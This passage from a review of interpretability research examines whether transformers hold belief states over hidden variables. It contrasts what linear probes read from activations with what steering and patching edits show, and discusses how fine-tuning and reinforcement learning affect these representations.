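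Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards separating a source into parts. Another possible explanation is that the ten dimensions account for most of the possible improvement in prediction, and that training makes large improvements early, whatever their form. The dimension count also leaves out 5 per cent of the variance, which could include information about connections between the processes.

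Separate subspaces could let someone steering a model change one aspect of its output without affecting the rest. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues mention this possibility, but in their experiments they read the subspaces without editing them.

### Mixtures of sources

The simplest mixture of sources uses two coins, A with a heads probability of 0.7 and B with a heads probability of 0.3. Someone picks a coin at random and keeps flipping it. After two heads and a tail,

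P(coin A) = (0.5 × 0.7² × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 0.7

The tail cancels one of the heads, so the observer's belief is the same as after a single head. The probability of heads on the next flip is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

A coin has no internal state, so the belief about which coin is active is all there is to track. When the sources have hidden states of their own, the observer needs a belief about each source's state as well. Ray and colleagues worked out in September 2026 how these fit together. Let w_A and w_B be the probabilities that each source is active, and let η_A and η_B be the beliefs that an observer would hold if certain of the source. The belief over all hidden states is the combined list

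(w_A η_A, w_B η_B)

The active source never changes, so when token x arrives, each half of the list is multiplied by its own source's matrix only. By the ordinary update rule, η_A T_A(x) equals P_A(x) η_A', where P_A(x) is the probability that source A gave to the token and η_A' is its updated belief. The same goes for B. Dividing by the total probability of the token gives another list of the same form, (w_A' η_A', w_B' η_B'), with the new weight

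w_A' = w_A P_A(x) / (w_A P_A(x) + w_B P_B(x))

Each source's belief therefore updates as if the other source did not exist, and a source's weight rises if it gave the token a higher probability than the other source did.

For two versions of Mess3, each half of the list is a point in a triangle, scaled down by that source's weight. As evidence builds up against a source, its triangle shrinks to a point. Plotted over all weights, the triangles form a cone with a fractal cross-section. Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on such a mixture, in which both sources used the same three tokens. On held-out contexts, a linear map recovered the combined beliefs with an R² of about 0.985. The combined belief has five free entries but the next-token forecast has only two, so the activations here contain much more than the next prediction requires. In this respect, the result is stronger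 than the original Mess3 result.

Ray and colleagues found that the geometry emerged most cleanly when training started from unusually small random weights. They connect this to a distinction in learning theory between networks that develop new internal features during training and networks that mostly reuse their initial random ones. They also point out that a network could instead hold the same information in the same number of dimensions by keeping each source's belief at full size and storing the weights separately. A linear map could then recover the weights and the beliefs but not their products. The geometry in which each belief is scaled by its weight follows only if the network's forecasts are linear and its updates are linear apart from the final division.

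Training on a mixture of sources also affects a network's predictions. In its July 2025 report, Simplex describes training networks on flips from 29 coins, with heads probabilities spaced evenly from 1/30 to 29/30, then testing them on the fair coin. Before any flips, an ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is correct for that coin. If the first flip is heads, the predictor shifts towards coins that favour heads and raises its forecast to 0.656. Its average loss on the fair coin then rises from 1 bit to about 1.07, and the loss takes many more flips to come back down. The trained networks' predictions also got worse before they improved, and the effect was larger when the training mixture contained more coins. A network's predictions on a prompt from a single source therefore depend on the other sources in its training data.

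### What an untrained network already contains

The linear fit in the mixture experiment had an R² of 0.985 for the trained transformer and 0.45 for one with random weights. Random attention and MLP layers still pass on information about recent tokens, and beliefs depend heavily on recent tokens, so a regression can reconstruct part of the belief from the untrained network's activations. Training reduced the unexplained variation from 55 per cent to 1.5 per cent, which is a large difference, but reporting the 0.985 alone would exaggerate what training contributed.

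For some sources there may be no difference. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states and six tokens. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93 when tokens were clear evidence of the state, 0.85 when the evidence was moderate and 0.78 when it was weak. But probes on untrained networks did about as well on a measure of the gap between the recovered and true beliefs, and probes given only the last four tokens, without a network, did as well or better.

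The networks in that study were trained very briefly, however. Each network in the main experiment can have had at most about 150 updates (1,200 sequences in batches of 256, with up to 30 passes), compared with around a million for the original Mess3 network. The belief geometry in Mess3 sharpens slowly, so longer training might have produced a difference. The study still gives good reason to distrust any belief probe that hasn't been compared with both an untrained network and a plain record of recent tokens.

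### Changing the belief

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from reading activations, which cannot show that the network uses what the map recovers. Abdullah X also intervened on the activations. He sorted them into four groups, matched the groups to the hidden states, and then replaced an activation with one from another sequence. When the tokens were clear evidence of the hidden state, a replacement from a different group changed the output distribution about 27 times as much as one from the same group. When the tokens were weak evidence, both kinds of replacement changed it very little. The groups seem to capture something that affects the output, but each replacement swaps the whole activation, so the effect may come from something other than the belief.

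Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran a more targeted test on the original Mess3 network. Like Shai and colleagues, they used least squares to fit a linear map from activations to beliefs. They then used the map to calculate what to add to an activation so that the map would give a different belief. If the network used those directions, its forecast should have changed to match the new belief, but it hardly changed.

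They then fitted the map again with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ‖W‖² on the size of the weights W. Edits based on this map changed the forecast mostly as the theory predicts. The average squared difference between the actual and the predicted forecast was about 0.002, compared with 0.21 for the least-squares map.

The reason for the difference is in how regression distributes its weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the least-squares weight is

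weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance of the activations)

If the activations barely vary along some direction, even a slight covariance with the target produces a large weight. Ridge regression adds λ/n to the variance in the denominator, where n is the number of examples, which keeps these weights small. In the Mess3 network, over 90 per cent of the least-squares map's squared weight lay on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. That variance may be only rounding error, and part of the failure could be peculiar to this network. Testing on held-out inputs would not have exposed the failure, because the least-squares map also predicted the beliefs more accurately than the ridge map there.

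However, the ridge map's reading error is about 40 times as large, and the triangle it recovers is visibly distorted. The directions that give a sharp picture of the fractal are thus different from the ones that can change the forecast, though both are in the same activations. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by trying a range of values and keeping the one whose edits worked best, so an experimenter who only reads activations would not know which map to trust.

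Their result shows that the Mess3 network's output depends on directions from which its beliefs can be approximately read. It does not show that the network carries a belief forward, because they edited the activation just before the logits. An edit there can affect only the next-token forecast, and in Mess3 the forecast and the belief determine each other. In the post that first presented the fractal, Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network moves from one belief to the next as the update rule requires.

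A more demanding experiment would swap beliefs that differ only in their predictions for later tokens, as in the Zero-One-Random example, and check those tokens. Another would shift weight towards one source in a mixture and check whether the network's text continues to resemble that source's output. Neither Abdullah X nor Emneby and colleagues tested for these delayed effects.

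## Do models trained on ordinary text hold belief states?

In the experiments on artificial sequences, the researchers knew the matrices T(x), so they had correct answers to check their results against. This isn't possible with ordinary text, because nobody knows what hidden states lie behind a newspaper article, how many there are, or how the writer moves between them.

A researcher could still choose a plausible variable, such as the tone of a document, label some text by hand and fit a probe, but a good fit would be weak evidence for belief states. The theory predicts specific probabilities at every token, based on what a reader could know so far, including how far they should move after an ambiguous word. Hand labels don't contain these probabilities because they record only the document's actual tone.

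### Planting a variable in text

One way around the problem is to generate text with a known hidden variable. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a language model, the teacher, while it generated a training corpus. The teacher was Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Jerpelea picked eight features from a sparse autoencoder for one of the teacher's middle layers. The features' directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and the features are not normally active together. Exactly one of them was used to steer the teacher at every token.

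A hidden Markov model with eight states arranged in a ring determined which one. At each token it stays in its current state with probability 0.95 or moves to one of the two neighbours, with probability 0.025 each, so a state lasts about 20 tokens on average. The resulting text rambles but still looks like web prose. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a 110-million-parameter transformer, the student, on them from scratch. The student had no access to the teacher or the planted states.

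This design makes the ideal beliefs computable. For any text so far, the teacher gives the next token x a probability Pⱼ(x) when steered along direction j. If Tᵢⱼ is the probability that the ring moves from state i to state j, the entries of the token matrices are

T(x)ᵢⱼ = Tᵢⱼ × Pⱼ(x)

and the belief update works as before, except that Pⱼ(x) has to be computed afresh for each context. Jerpelea also had to recompute the teacher's unsteered activations for the earlier text at every step. Otherwise, past steering would have lingered inside the teacher and influenced later words in ways that no reader of the text could work out.

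Even the ideal observer identifies the current state only 76.2 per cent of the time. Each token carries roughly 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the planted variable, and singling out one of eight equally likely states takes three bits.

Ridge regression from the student's activations to the observer's beliefs reached an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. When Jerpelea guessed the state with the highest recovered probability, the guess was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

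To test how much of this result reflects belief updating, Jerpelea trained a control student on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability. This student saw the same eight steering directions but had no ring to learn. On the ring documents, its R² was 0.41 and its accuracy 0.52. A network can therefore get most of the original score just by recognising how each direction affects recent words. Jerpelea takes the remaining 0.08 as evidence that the original student also learned how the states follow one another. A further test supports this: the two students scored the same on tokens before a document's first switch, where there is no earlier state to reason from. The original student's advantage appears only after that switch, as the theory predicts, but it is small and comes from one ring and one choice of features.

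### A false ring and a fainter one

Jerpelea also asked how the student arranges the eight states themselves, rather than beliefs about them. Averaging the activations over all tokens written in each state gave eight points. The points formed a circle when plotted on their first two principal components, in exactly the order of the ring.

This circle could have appeared even if the student had learned nothing about the ring. Just after the variable moves from state 2 to state 3, for example, the activations still reflect words written in state 2. The previous state is always a neighbour, so this leftover context pulls each state's average activation towards those of its neighbours, which alone can arrange arbitrary points in a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the circle disappeared.

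A circle might still exist in a plane with less variance. To look for one, Jerpelea fitted a pattern from Fourier analysis. If μᵢ is the average activation in state i, measured from the mean of all eight, the pattern is

μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

where u and v are the two directions that give the best fit. The fit explained 38 per cent of the variance among the averages. Jerpelea then repeated it for every possible way of ordering eight states around a ring, of which there are 2,520. The true order fitted best of all. In the control students it ranked somewhere in the middle.

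The ranking is more impressive than the 38 per cent. For any eight points, the fit explains an average of 2/7 of the variance (about 29 per cent) across all orderings, so the true ring's 38 per cent is only moderately above average.

The arrangement may also be more closely tied to the beliefs than Jerpelea suggests. Even before the first switch, an observer cannot be sure that no switch has happened, and any switch would have been to a neighbour. When the true state is 3, the observer's average belief therefore gives slightly more weight to states 2 and 4 than to distant ones. If the student stores such beliefs linearly, its averages would show a faint ring for that reason alone.

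Jerpelea did not edit the student's activations, so we don't know whether its output depends on either the beliefs or the ring. The experiment does show that a transformer can pick up a weak hidden variable while also learning everything else it needs to predict prose. The variable is artificial, as Jerpelea acknowledges, and natural text may contain no variable with such simple dynamics.

### A known source in the prompt

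Researchers can also take a model already trained on ordinary text and put output from an artificial source in its prompt. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 open models long strings of tokens from hidden Markov models. The models had to work out the rules of each source from the string. As the strings grew longer, the models' forecasts generally approached those of an observer who knew the rules from the start. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, linear probes recovered the beliefs for a three-state source, and the familiar triangle appeared, though it was visibly noisy.

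Dai and colleagues then edited the activations to match the beliefs for a different string. Edits at later layers moved the forecast towards the one the new beliefs imply. When the source changed slowly and emitted noisy tokens, the beliefs were already readable at the first few layers, but edits there failed. Even replacing the whole activation at the edited position did not work, presumably because later layers could still collect the evidence from earlier positions. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the beliefs were readable but the edits failed throughout. Replacing the whole activation at the last layer also replaces the forecast, so a failure there means OLMo's forecasts did not follow from the beliefs.

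Dai and colleagues also compared the true belief with cruder summaries of the past. Among these, a weighted combination of the last few tokens, with weights learned from the prompt, had the strongest effect on forecasts across different kinds of source. They conclude that the models approximate the ideal forecast from a limited window rather than updating the belief exactly at each token. A high R² for the true belief cannot rule this out, because recent tokens largely determine that belief.

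### Searching for simplexes without labels

Neither approach shows what a model does with natural hidden variables. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for these directly in Gemma-2-9B running on web text. With no known correct answers to check against, the search relied on the shape of the activations. If a model holds a belief about three options, some part of its activations should fill a triangle, with confident cases near the corners.

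Ray and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason to look for belief states in small groups of directions. Since the belief geometry of a ruled-out source shrinks to a point, only a few groups of directions should be active at any moment, but each group should span several dimensions. A single SAE feature would capture only part of such a group.

Levinson began the search with a 16,384-feature SAE for layer 20 of the model. A clustering algorithm sorted the features into groups whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. Levinson ran it twice, once with 512 groups and once with 768. Levinson then isolated each promising group's contribution to the activation by setting all other features to zero.

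A small network called AANet then fitted a simplex to each group's contributions. It gives each token a position in the simplex, expressed as weights that add up to one, and learns to reconstruct the token's contribution from that position alone. Levinson tried simplexes with two to seven corners and kept groups where adding corners improved the reconstruction sharply up to some number, at least three, and only slightly after that. This left 13 candidates, 11 of them triangles. Only three randomly assembled groups passed the same screening.

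Even a group that fits well may not encode a belief. Suppose one feature is active on legal text, another on recipes and a third on computer code. Together they produce a triangle with one corner for each kind of text, even if the model never represents, say, a 70 per cent chance that the text is a recipe. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, because the features divide up the kinds of text like tiles.

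To detect tiling, Levinson compared how well the simplex position and each single feature in the group predicted the model's probabilities for 50 possible next tokens. Under tiling, the best single feature should do as well as the position. Levinson ran the test once on examples near the corners and once on examples in the interior, where a real mixture should matter more. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version, and two of those passed both. None of the three random groups passed either. In the clearest case, the position predicted the token probabilities near the corners with an average R² of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the best feature.

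Five candidate groups passed and none of the three random groups did, but this is limited evidence that the candidates differ from random groups. If passing had nothing to do with how the groups were formed, all three random groups would still fail about 29 per cent of the time. Two of the random groups were also much larger than any candidate, with 47 and 51 features compared with at most 26, so there were more chances for a single feature to match the position.

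The test also doesn't fully exclude tiling. In the example with three kinds of text, the position shows which of the three is present, but the recipe feature only separates recipes from the other two. The position could therefore predict better than the recipe feature even if the model were always certain. Comparing the position with several features at once would be a fairer test.

### The one group that also steered

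A language model could describe the corners of eight candidates well enough for Levinson to test steering. Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner, let the steered model continue the text, and had another model judge whether the continuation matched the corner's description.

| Group | Steering score | Passed the predictive test? |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 0.419 | Yes, near the corners only |
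| Second-best candidate | 0.356 | No |
| Best random group | 0.358 | No |
| Other random groups | 0.272 and 0.150 | No |

The best candidate is a group of six features whose corners seemed to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. Levinson singles it out as the only group where prediction and steering agree. However, no other group could have shown this, because the other four that passed the predictive test did not qualify for the steering test.

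This group also has its own problems. Levinson calls the second-person corner a phantom vertex. The judge recognised its description in only about 7 per cent of unsteered samples, yet 78 per cent of examples near a corner were near this one, so it may be a default position for miscellaneous text. Position in the interior of the triangle had no predictive value. At each corner, a single feature supplies at least 97 per cent of the group's activity, which is what tiling would produce. The existing labels for those three features refer to code, charities and conversational phrases, none of which is obviously about grammatical person.

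The method can find belief geometry when it is present. On a small transformer trained on five combined processes, it recovered a separate group of features for each process, and the groups predicted the true beliefs with an average R² of 0.61. Levinson calls the Gemma findings preliminary. They are best treated as candidates for further study, and confirming any of them would require text where the true state is known.

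### Emotions as a story unfolds

A model's own answers can also serve as the target. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories. After each sentence, they asked it how happy the story was on a scale from 0 to 10, and likewise for sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They used the model's probabilities for all eleven possible answers:

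rating = (1/10) Σᵢ i × P(answer is i), for i from 0 to 10

The ratings change with the plot. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole and rises again when he rescues the creatures trapped there.

Bigelow and colleagues then ran the stories without any question and recorded the activation at the end of each sentence. Linear probes predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09, or just under one point on the original scale, so the activations contained this information before anyone asked about emotions. Emotions that were close together in the ratings were also close together in the activations, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of distances. The arrangement resembled one that psychologists find when people rate emotion words by how pleasant and how energetic the emotions are.

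Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* describes each moment of a story as a belief state and the story as a path through a space of such states. Interventions give this picture some support. When Bigelow and colleagues steered the model towards sadness, ratings for anger rose and ratings for happiness fell. Across pairs of emotions, these side effects correlated at 0.65 with the distances between the emotions, so an operator can use the distances to partly predict what else a steering vector will change. Steering with a probe's weights at a single layer did not work because later layers corrected for the change, so the researchers had to steer seven layers at once. Vectors made from a difference of means did work at a single layer.

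These ratings are beliefs only in a loose sense. A sadness rating of 0.5 could mean that the model estimates the story is moderately sad, or that it gives equal probability to very sad and not sad at all, since both give the same average. The experiment also has no ideal observer against which to check how much a rating should change after a given sentence. The researchers chose the six emotions, and a set of arbitrary concepts could be read almost as accurately, with an error of 0.11. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model keeps a running estimate of a story's current state, and that steering can shift it, but it does not test whether the estimate follows Bayes' rule.

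### How far the toy results carry over

Work on small networks suggests that training on next-token prediction makes a transformer track hidden variables that help it predict. This claim holds up fairly well in more realistic settings, but the evidence for the exact geometry is much weaker. The original Mess3 network had only one small belief to track. A language model must represent a vast number of variables in the same activations, and training puts little pressure on it to be precise about a variable that barely improves its predictions. The low R² for Jerpelea's planted variable is therefore unsurprising.

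It is also unclear what shape belief states would take in these models. Ray and colleagues point out that the sources behind real text overlap, some sharing nearly all their structure and others almost none, so researchers who search for separate triangles may be looking for the wrong shape. The strongest evidence of belief geometry in models trained on ordinary text comes from artificial sources in the prompt. None of these experiments shows that a model reading prose holds a distribution over natural hidden states that matches an ideal observer's.

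### After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Shai and colleagues derive belief states from next-token prediction, but developers also train chat models in a later stage called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. Neither method does much to preserve distinctions that only helped the model predict text.

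Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied what happens to such distinctions in small transformers. Their main artificial data source has two independent hidden variables. They pretrained the networks as usual, then trained them to choose a token at marked positions, with a reward that depended on only one of the variables. Each class of correct tokens had two members that earned the same reward, but which one was more likely to come next in the data depended on the other variable.

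The belief about this unrewarded variable could then change in one of three ways. It could be erased from the activations. It could be rerouted, meaning that it stays readable but the network's choices no longer depend on it. Or it could be rescaled, meaning that it stays readable and the choices still depend on it, but it accounts for a smaller share of the activations' variance.

Much depends on whether the training includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

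P_new(token) ∝ P_old(token) × exp(expected reward / β)

The probabilities of two tokens with the same expected reward are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio cannot change. If the pretrained network made one token three times as likely as the other because of its belief about the unrewarded variable, the new network must keep that ratio, and it needs the belief to do so. Without an anchor, the reward does not determine the ratio. In supervised fine-tuning, the ratio depends on the examples the author writes.

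Trained networks behaved much as this argument predicts. The figures below are relative to the network before post-training. The readability column covers the part of the belief that affects the next token.

| Post-training method | Readability | Effect on choices | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.37–0.41 |
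| Reinforcement learning, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |

In every case the belief remained readable, even after fine-tuning removed most of its influence. Li and colleagues could erase part of it only by training ten times as long while constantly and strongly pushing all weights toward zero. Even then, the only distinctions almost completely erased were those that mattered to neither the reward nor the next token.

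They also compared base and post-trained versions of three Qwen models, using a method from Daniel Balcells and colleagues in which the model reads an artificial source in its prompt. The best R² for the beliefs changed by at most 0.05, and steering along the probed directions still changed the forecasts. But activations in the later half of the network spread over fewer dimensions after post-training, and a standard measure of this spread fell by 12 to 19 per cent. Someone who looked only at that measure might have concluded that post-training had destroyed information.

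When Li and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning on two Qwen base models, the anchor again preserved the original preferences between equally rewarded tokens, although with a weak anchor the preferences first overshot and took thousands of steps to return. Without the anchor, the language models exaggerated their existing preferences, with log-odds ten to twenty times as large, whereas most of the small transformers had settled on one token per class whatever the context. Li and colleagues do not know why the results differ. The difference matters in practice because, as they note, most current recipes for reinforcement learning leave out the anchor.

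These tests show that post-training leaves largely intact a model's ability to form beliefs about a source it first encounters in its prompt. They do not address whether a chat model keeps what it learned in pretraining about natural variables, such as the kind of person who is writing.

For an auditor comparing a model before and after training, the more immediate concern is that a probe may fail even when the model still holds the belief. In the small networks, anchored training rotated the directions that carry the belief by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe fitted before post-training then failed, while a new one recovered the belief almost fully. The type of probe matters too. In a constructed example, Li and colleagues shrank the belief's directions to 3 per cent of their size and adjusted the readout so that the output stayed the same. A least-squares probe still had an R² of 0.954, but the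 R² of a ridge probe fell to 0.139. Ridge regression was the method that gave usable directions for editing the Mess3 network, so the best probe for choosing where to intervene may fail to detect a belief whose directions have only shrunk.

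## What does reading or changing an activation prove?

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, a₁ and a₂, and both equal the same variable z on every input. The rest of the model ignores a₁ and computes

output = 3a₂

A probe on a₁ reads z perfectly, yet adding 1 to a₁ doesn't change the output. Adding 1 to a₂ raises the output by 3. Because the two entries are equal on every input, no amount of observation can show which one affects the output, but editing each entry once can.

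A probe can also combine the entries. The prediction w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ equals z whenever the two weights add up to one, so infinitely many probes predict z perfectly. A researcher might use one of these probes to edit the activation, by adding the multiple of the probe's weights that raises its prediction by 1. The effect of the edit then depends on which probe the researcher used.

| Probe weights (w₁, w₂) | Edit that raises the reading by 1 | Change in output |
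|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | +3 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) | +3 |
| (5, −4) | (0.12, −0.10) | −0.29 |

If z itself rose by 1, the output would rise by 3. Changing the activations along the weights of the (5, −4) probe therefore moves the output slightly the wrong way, although that probe reads z as well as the others. Its weights equal (1/2, 1/2) plus 4.5 times (1, −1). The activations do not vary along (1, −1), so no data could rule out that part of the weights. The least-squares map that Emneby and colleagues fitted to the Mess3 network failed for a similar reason. Ridge regression, which worked there, would choose equal weights here because it penalises large ones.

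The edit (1, 1) has the right effect, but it changes both entries at once, so someone who tried only this edit might conclude that the model uses a₁. Replacing a whole activation, as Abdullah X did in small transformers, has the same weakness.

### Edits that the model can bypass

In a transformer, an edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the next-token prediction depends only on the last layer's activation at the last token, so anything relevant in the prompt has to reach that activation. Attention provides many routes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes one in which information stays at an earlier token until it is needed. Attention copies identifying information to two places. One copy is next to the stored information and works like an address, and the other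 is at a later token and works like a pointer. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information.

Suppose a model stores z at both an early token and the last token, and a late layer reads the early copy to compute the output. A researcher who edits the copy at the last token will see no change, even though the model uses z. If the output is instead three times the average of the two copies, adding 1 to one copy raises the output by 1.5, half of what the researcher expected. Dai and colleagues probably ran into this problem when they edited beliefs at early layers without effect.

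If changing a variable in one place leaves the output unchanged, this shows only that the output did not depend on that copy of the variable. To rule out the variable altogether, a researcher would have to change it at every position and layer where the model might store it, and so would need to know where those are.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals to work out what an experiment can support. In the two-entry model, anyone who observes that a₁ is 5 can predict an output of 15, because a₂ must be 5 as well. Setting a₁ to 5 leaves the output wherever it was. Pearl writes the act of setting a variable as do(a₁ = 5), so the difference is

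P(output | a₁ = 5) ≠ P(output | do(a₁ = 5))

Probes and SAEs provide evidence about what activations correlate with. So do the labels that people attach to features. The label "Italian cities", for example, may predict exactly when a feature is active even if the feature has no effect on what the model writes. Patching, ablation and steering provide evidence about how activations affect the model's output, usually as an average over a set of prompts. An average does not establish how an edit would change one particular reply, since an edit that works on most prompts may fail on that one.

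One part of testing a counterfactual is easier in networks than in medicine. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, but a doctor cannot give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. It is harder to decide what a counterfactual question means. To answer "What if the model had taken this request to be harmless?", a researcher must choose which activations should change along with that judgement and which should stay as they were.

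Even evidence of the right kind can fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. An intervention may not reveal such differences either. Suppose a₁ and a₂ both equal a positive number z, and the output is three times the larger of the two. Raising a₂ by 1 is sufficient to change the output, which rises by 3. But setting a₂ to zero has no effect, because a₁ still equals z. A researcher who only raised a₂ might call it the mechanism behind the output, while one who only set it to zero might dismiss it.

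Researchers often describe their results in words that blur these differences. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. A typical example is using the verb "encodes" to describe the result of a patching experiment. They graded the claims largely by their verbs and acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be habits of the field, so the study is evidence of loose language more than of false findings.

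Successful steering can lead to the same kind of overstatement, because a vector that controls a behaviour need not be a variable that the model computes with. A vector that makes replies more polite might mix politeness with formality, or work through a shortcut that the model does not use on ordinary text. Before concluding that the model represents politeness, Joshi and colleagues would want to see that the vector works on new kinds of text and does not change other behaviour. Ideally, they would also want to see that its effects combine with the rest of the model's computation as a real variable's would.

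### Readable variables that do not steer

In 2019, before current language models, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to guard against reading too much into probe results. In a control task, a researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains a probe to predict it. A probe that does nearly as well on these labels as on real grammatical categories may simply have memorised words. Control tasks can show when a probe learns too much by itself, but not whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

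Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, used an effect from behavioural economics to test whether models use what their activations represent. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, one they have not yet paid, because another gamble could win the money back. They tend to take less after a realised loss, one they have already paid. Walsh and Barkett gave 25 language models such scenarios and asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The wagers depended on the scenario but did not follow the human pattern. For example, larger realised losses led to higher wagers.

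They then looked for the distinction between settled and open outcomes inside Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they subtracted the mean layer 18 activation for open outcomes from the mean for settled ones. The settled prompt lay further along the resulting direction in 91 per cent of 756 new pairs, and in 81 per cent of pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice. The distinction can therefore be read from the activations, though less reliably in the prompts where it was supposed to matter.

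Steering along the direction had almost no effect on wagers. At strengths from 50 to 150, the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs. At a strength of −50, which should have lowered the average, it rose by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength.

One explanation is that Gemma's wagers don't depend on whether an outcome is settled. This fits the correlation of only 0.07, within matched pairs, between the difference in position along the direction and the difference in wagers. If so, the vector had nothing to control, and the experiment shows a variable that can be read from the activations but that the model does not use for this decision.

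But the edit may also have failed to change the information it targeted. Walsh and Barkett changed one layer at the final token only, so later layers could still get the original information from the rest of the prompt. They argue that the edit was not simply too weak, because if it were, a negative strength should at least have reversed the sign of the effect. However, −50 was the only negative strength they tried on wagers. If strengths and positions along the direction are in the same units, that is about a third of the natural gap of 137 between settled and open versions of these prompts. The effect of an edit that small could easily be lost in the noise, particularly since about a quarter of the steered responses had no valid match for comparison.

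Even a vector that changes a model's answers about risk may not change its risky behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of making steering vectors on four open models. They applied the same edits at the same strength while the models either filled in a questionnaire about risk or performed a risk-taking task. The directions that controlled what the models reported about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that controlled what they did.

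### Choosing features by reading alone

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares reading and steering more broadly, although its main purpose is to test AI agents. Each agent is a language model that receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and has to find the best match among the 131,072 features of an SAE for the chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent can write test texts and see which features they activate, but it cannot try steering, so it has to choose by reading alone.

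Tan and colleagues then measured selectivity and steering separately. For selectivity, they calculated the probability p that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it, and rescaled it:

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2p − 1)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100. For steering, another language model rated how strongly the steered text expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is this rating minus the rating of unsteered text or of text steered in a random direction, whichever is higher, as a percentage of 4.

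Across 20 concepts, the best agent on selectivity scored 92.91, compared with 98.92 for reference features chosen by experts. The best agent on steering scored 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the reference features, so the agents were much closer to the experts at reading than at steering. Even the reference features, which separated texts almost perfectly, raised the rating by only 2.3 points out of 4 on average.

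The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because some reference features came from a public collection that people already use for steering. Some agents also chose badly. For Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that had been more active on an English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81) in its own test, and the feature did not steer at all. Three other agents' features, which had missed some Portuguese sentences and responded to English ones, also failed to steer. Because these features detected Portuguese poorly, their failures are little evidence of whether a feature that detects its target well can also control behaviour.

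The real-estate task shows the difference between the two more clearly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a feature because it was slightly active on advertisements for other things, and chose a narrower one. Kimi K3 accepted the broader feature, which steered better, though the share of degenerate outputs rose from 32.5 to 52.5 per cent. Levinson's steering scores, which omit most of the best predictors, could not show this kind of trade-off.

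### When a reading counts as a belief

Readable variables sometimes do steer, and the truth of a statement appears to be one of them. Herrmann and Levinstein set out what a direction in a model's activations would have to do before it made sense to call it a belief. They mean belief in the everyday sense, such as taking "Paris is in France" to be true, and not a distribution over the hidden states of a source. They propose four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

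- Accuracy: the reading is mostly right about things the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: readings for related sentences fit together. If the model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, "Paris is not in France" should get about 0.1.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the distinction between true and false when it decides what to output.

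A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading, as the two philosophers had found in earlier work on probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probes classified over 80 per cent of statements correctly on a set of common facts. Accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 per cent when the philosophers added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A probe that responded to whether two words usually appear together would show the same drop, because negating a sentence changes whether it is true but not what it is about.

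Coherence does not show that readings track truth either, because readings that tracked whether most Westerners believe a sentence would pass many of the same consistency tests. Of the four criteria, use is the only one that requires evidence from outside the readings.

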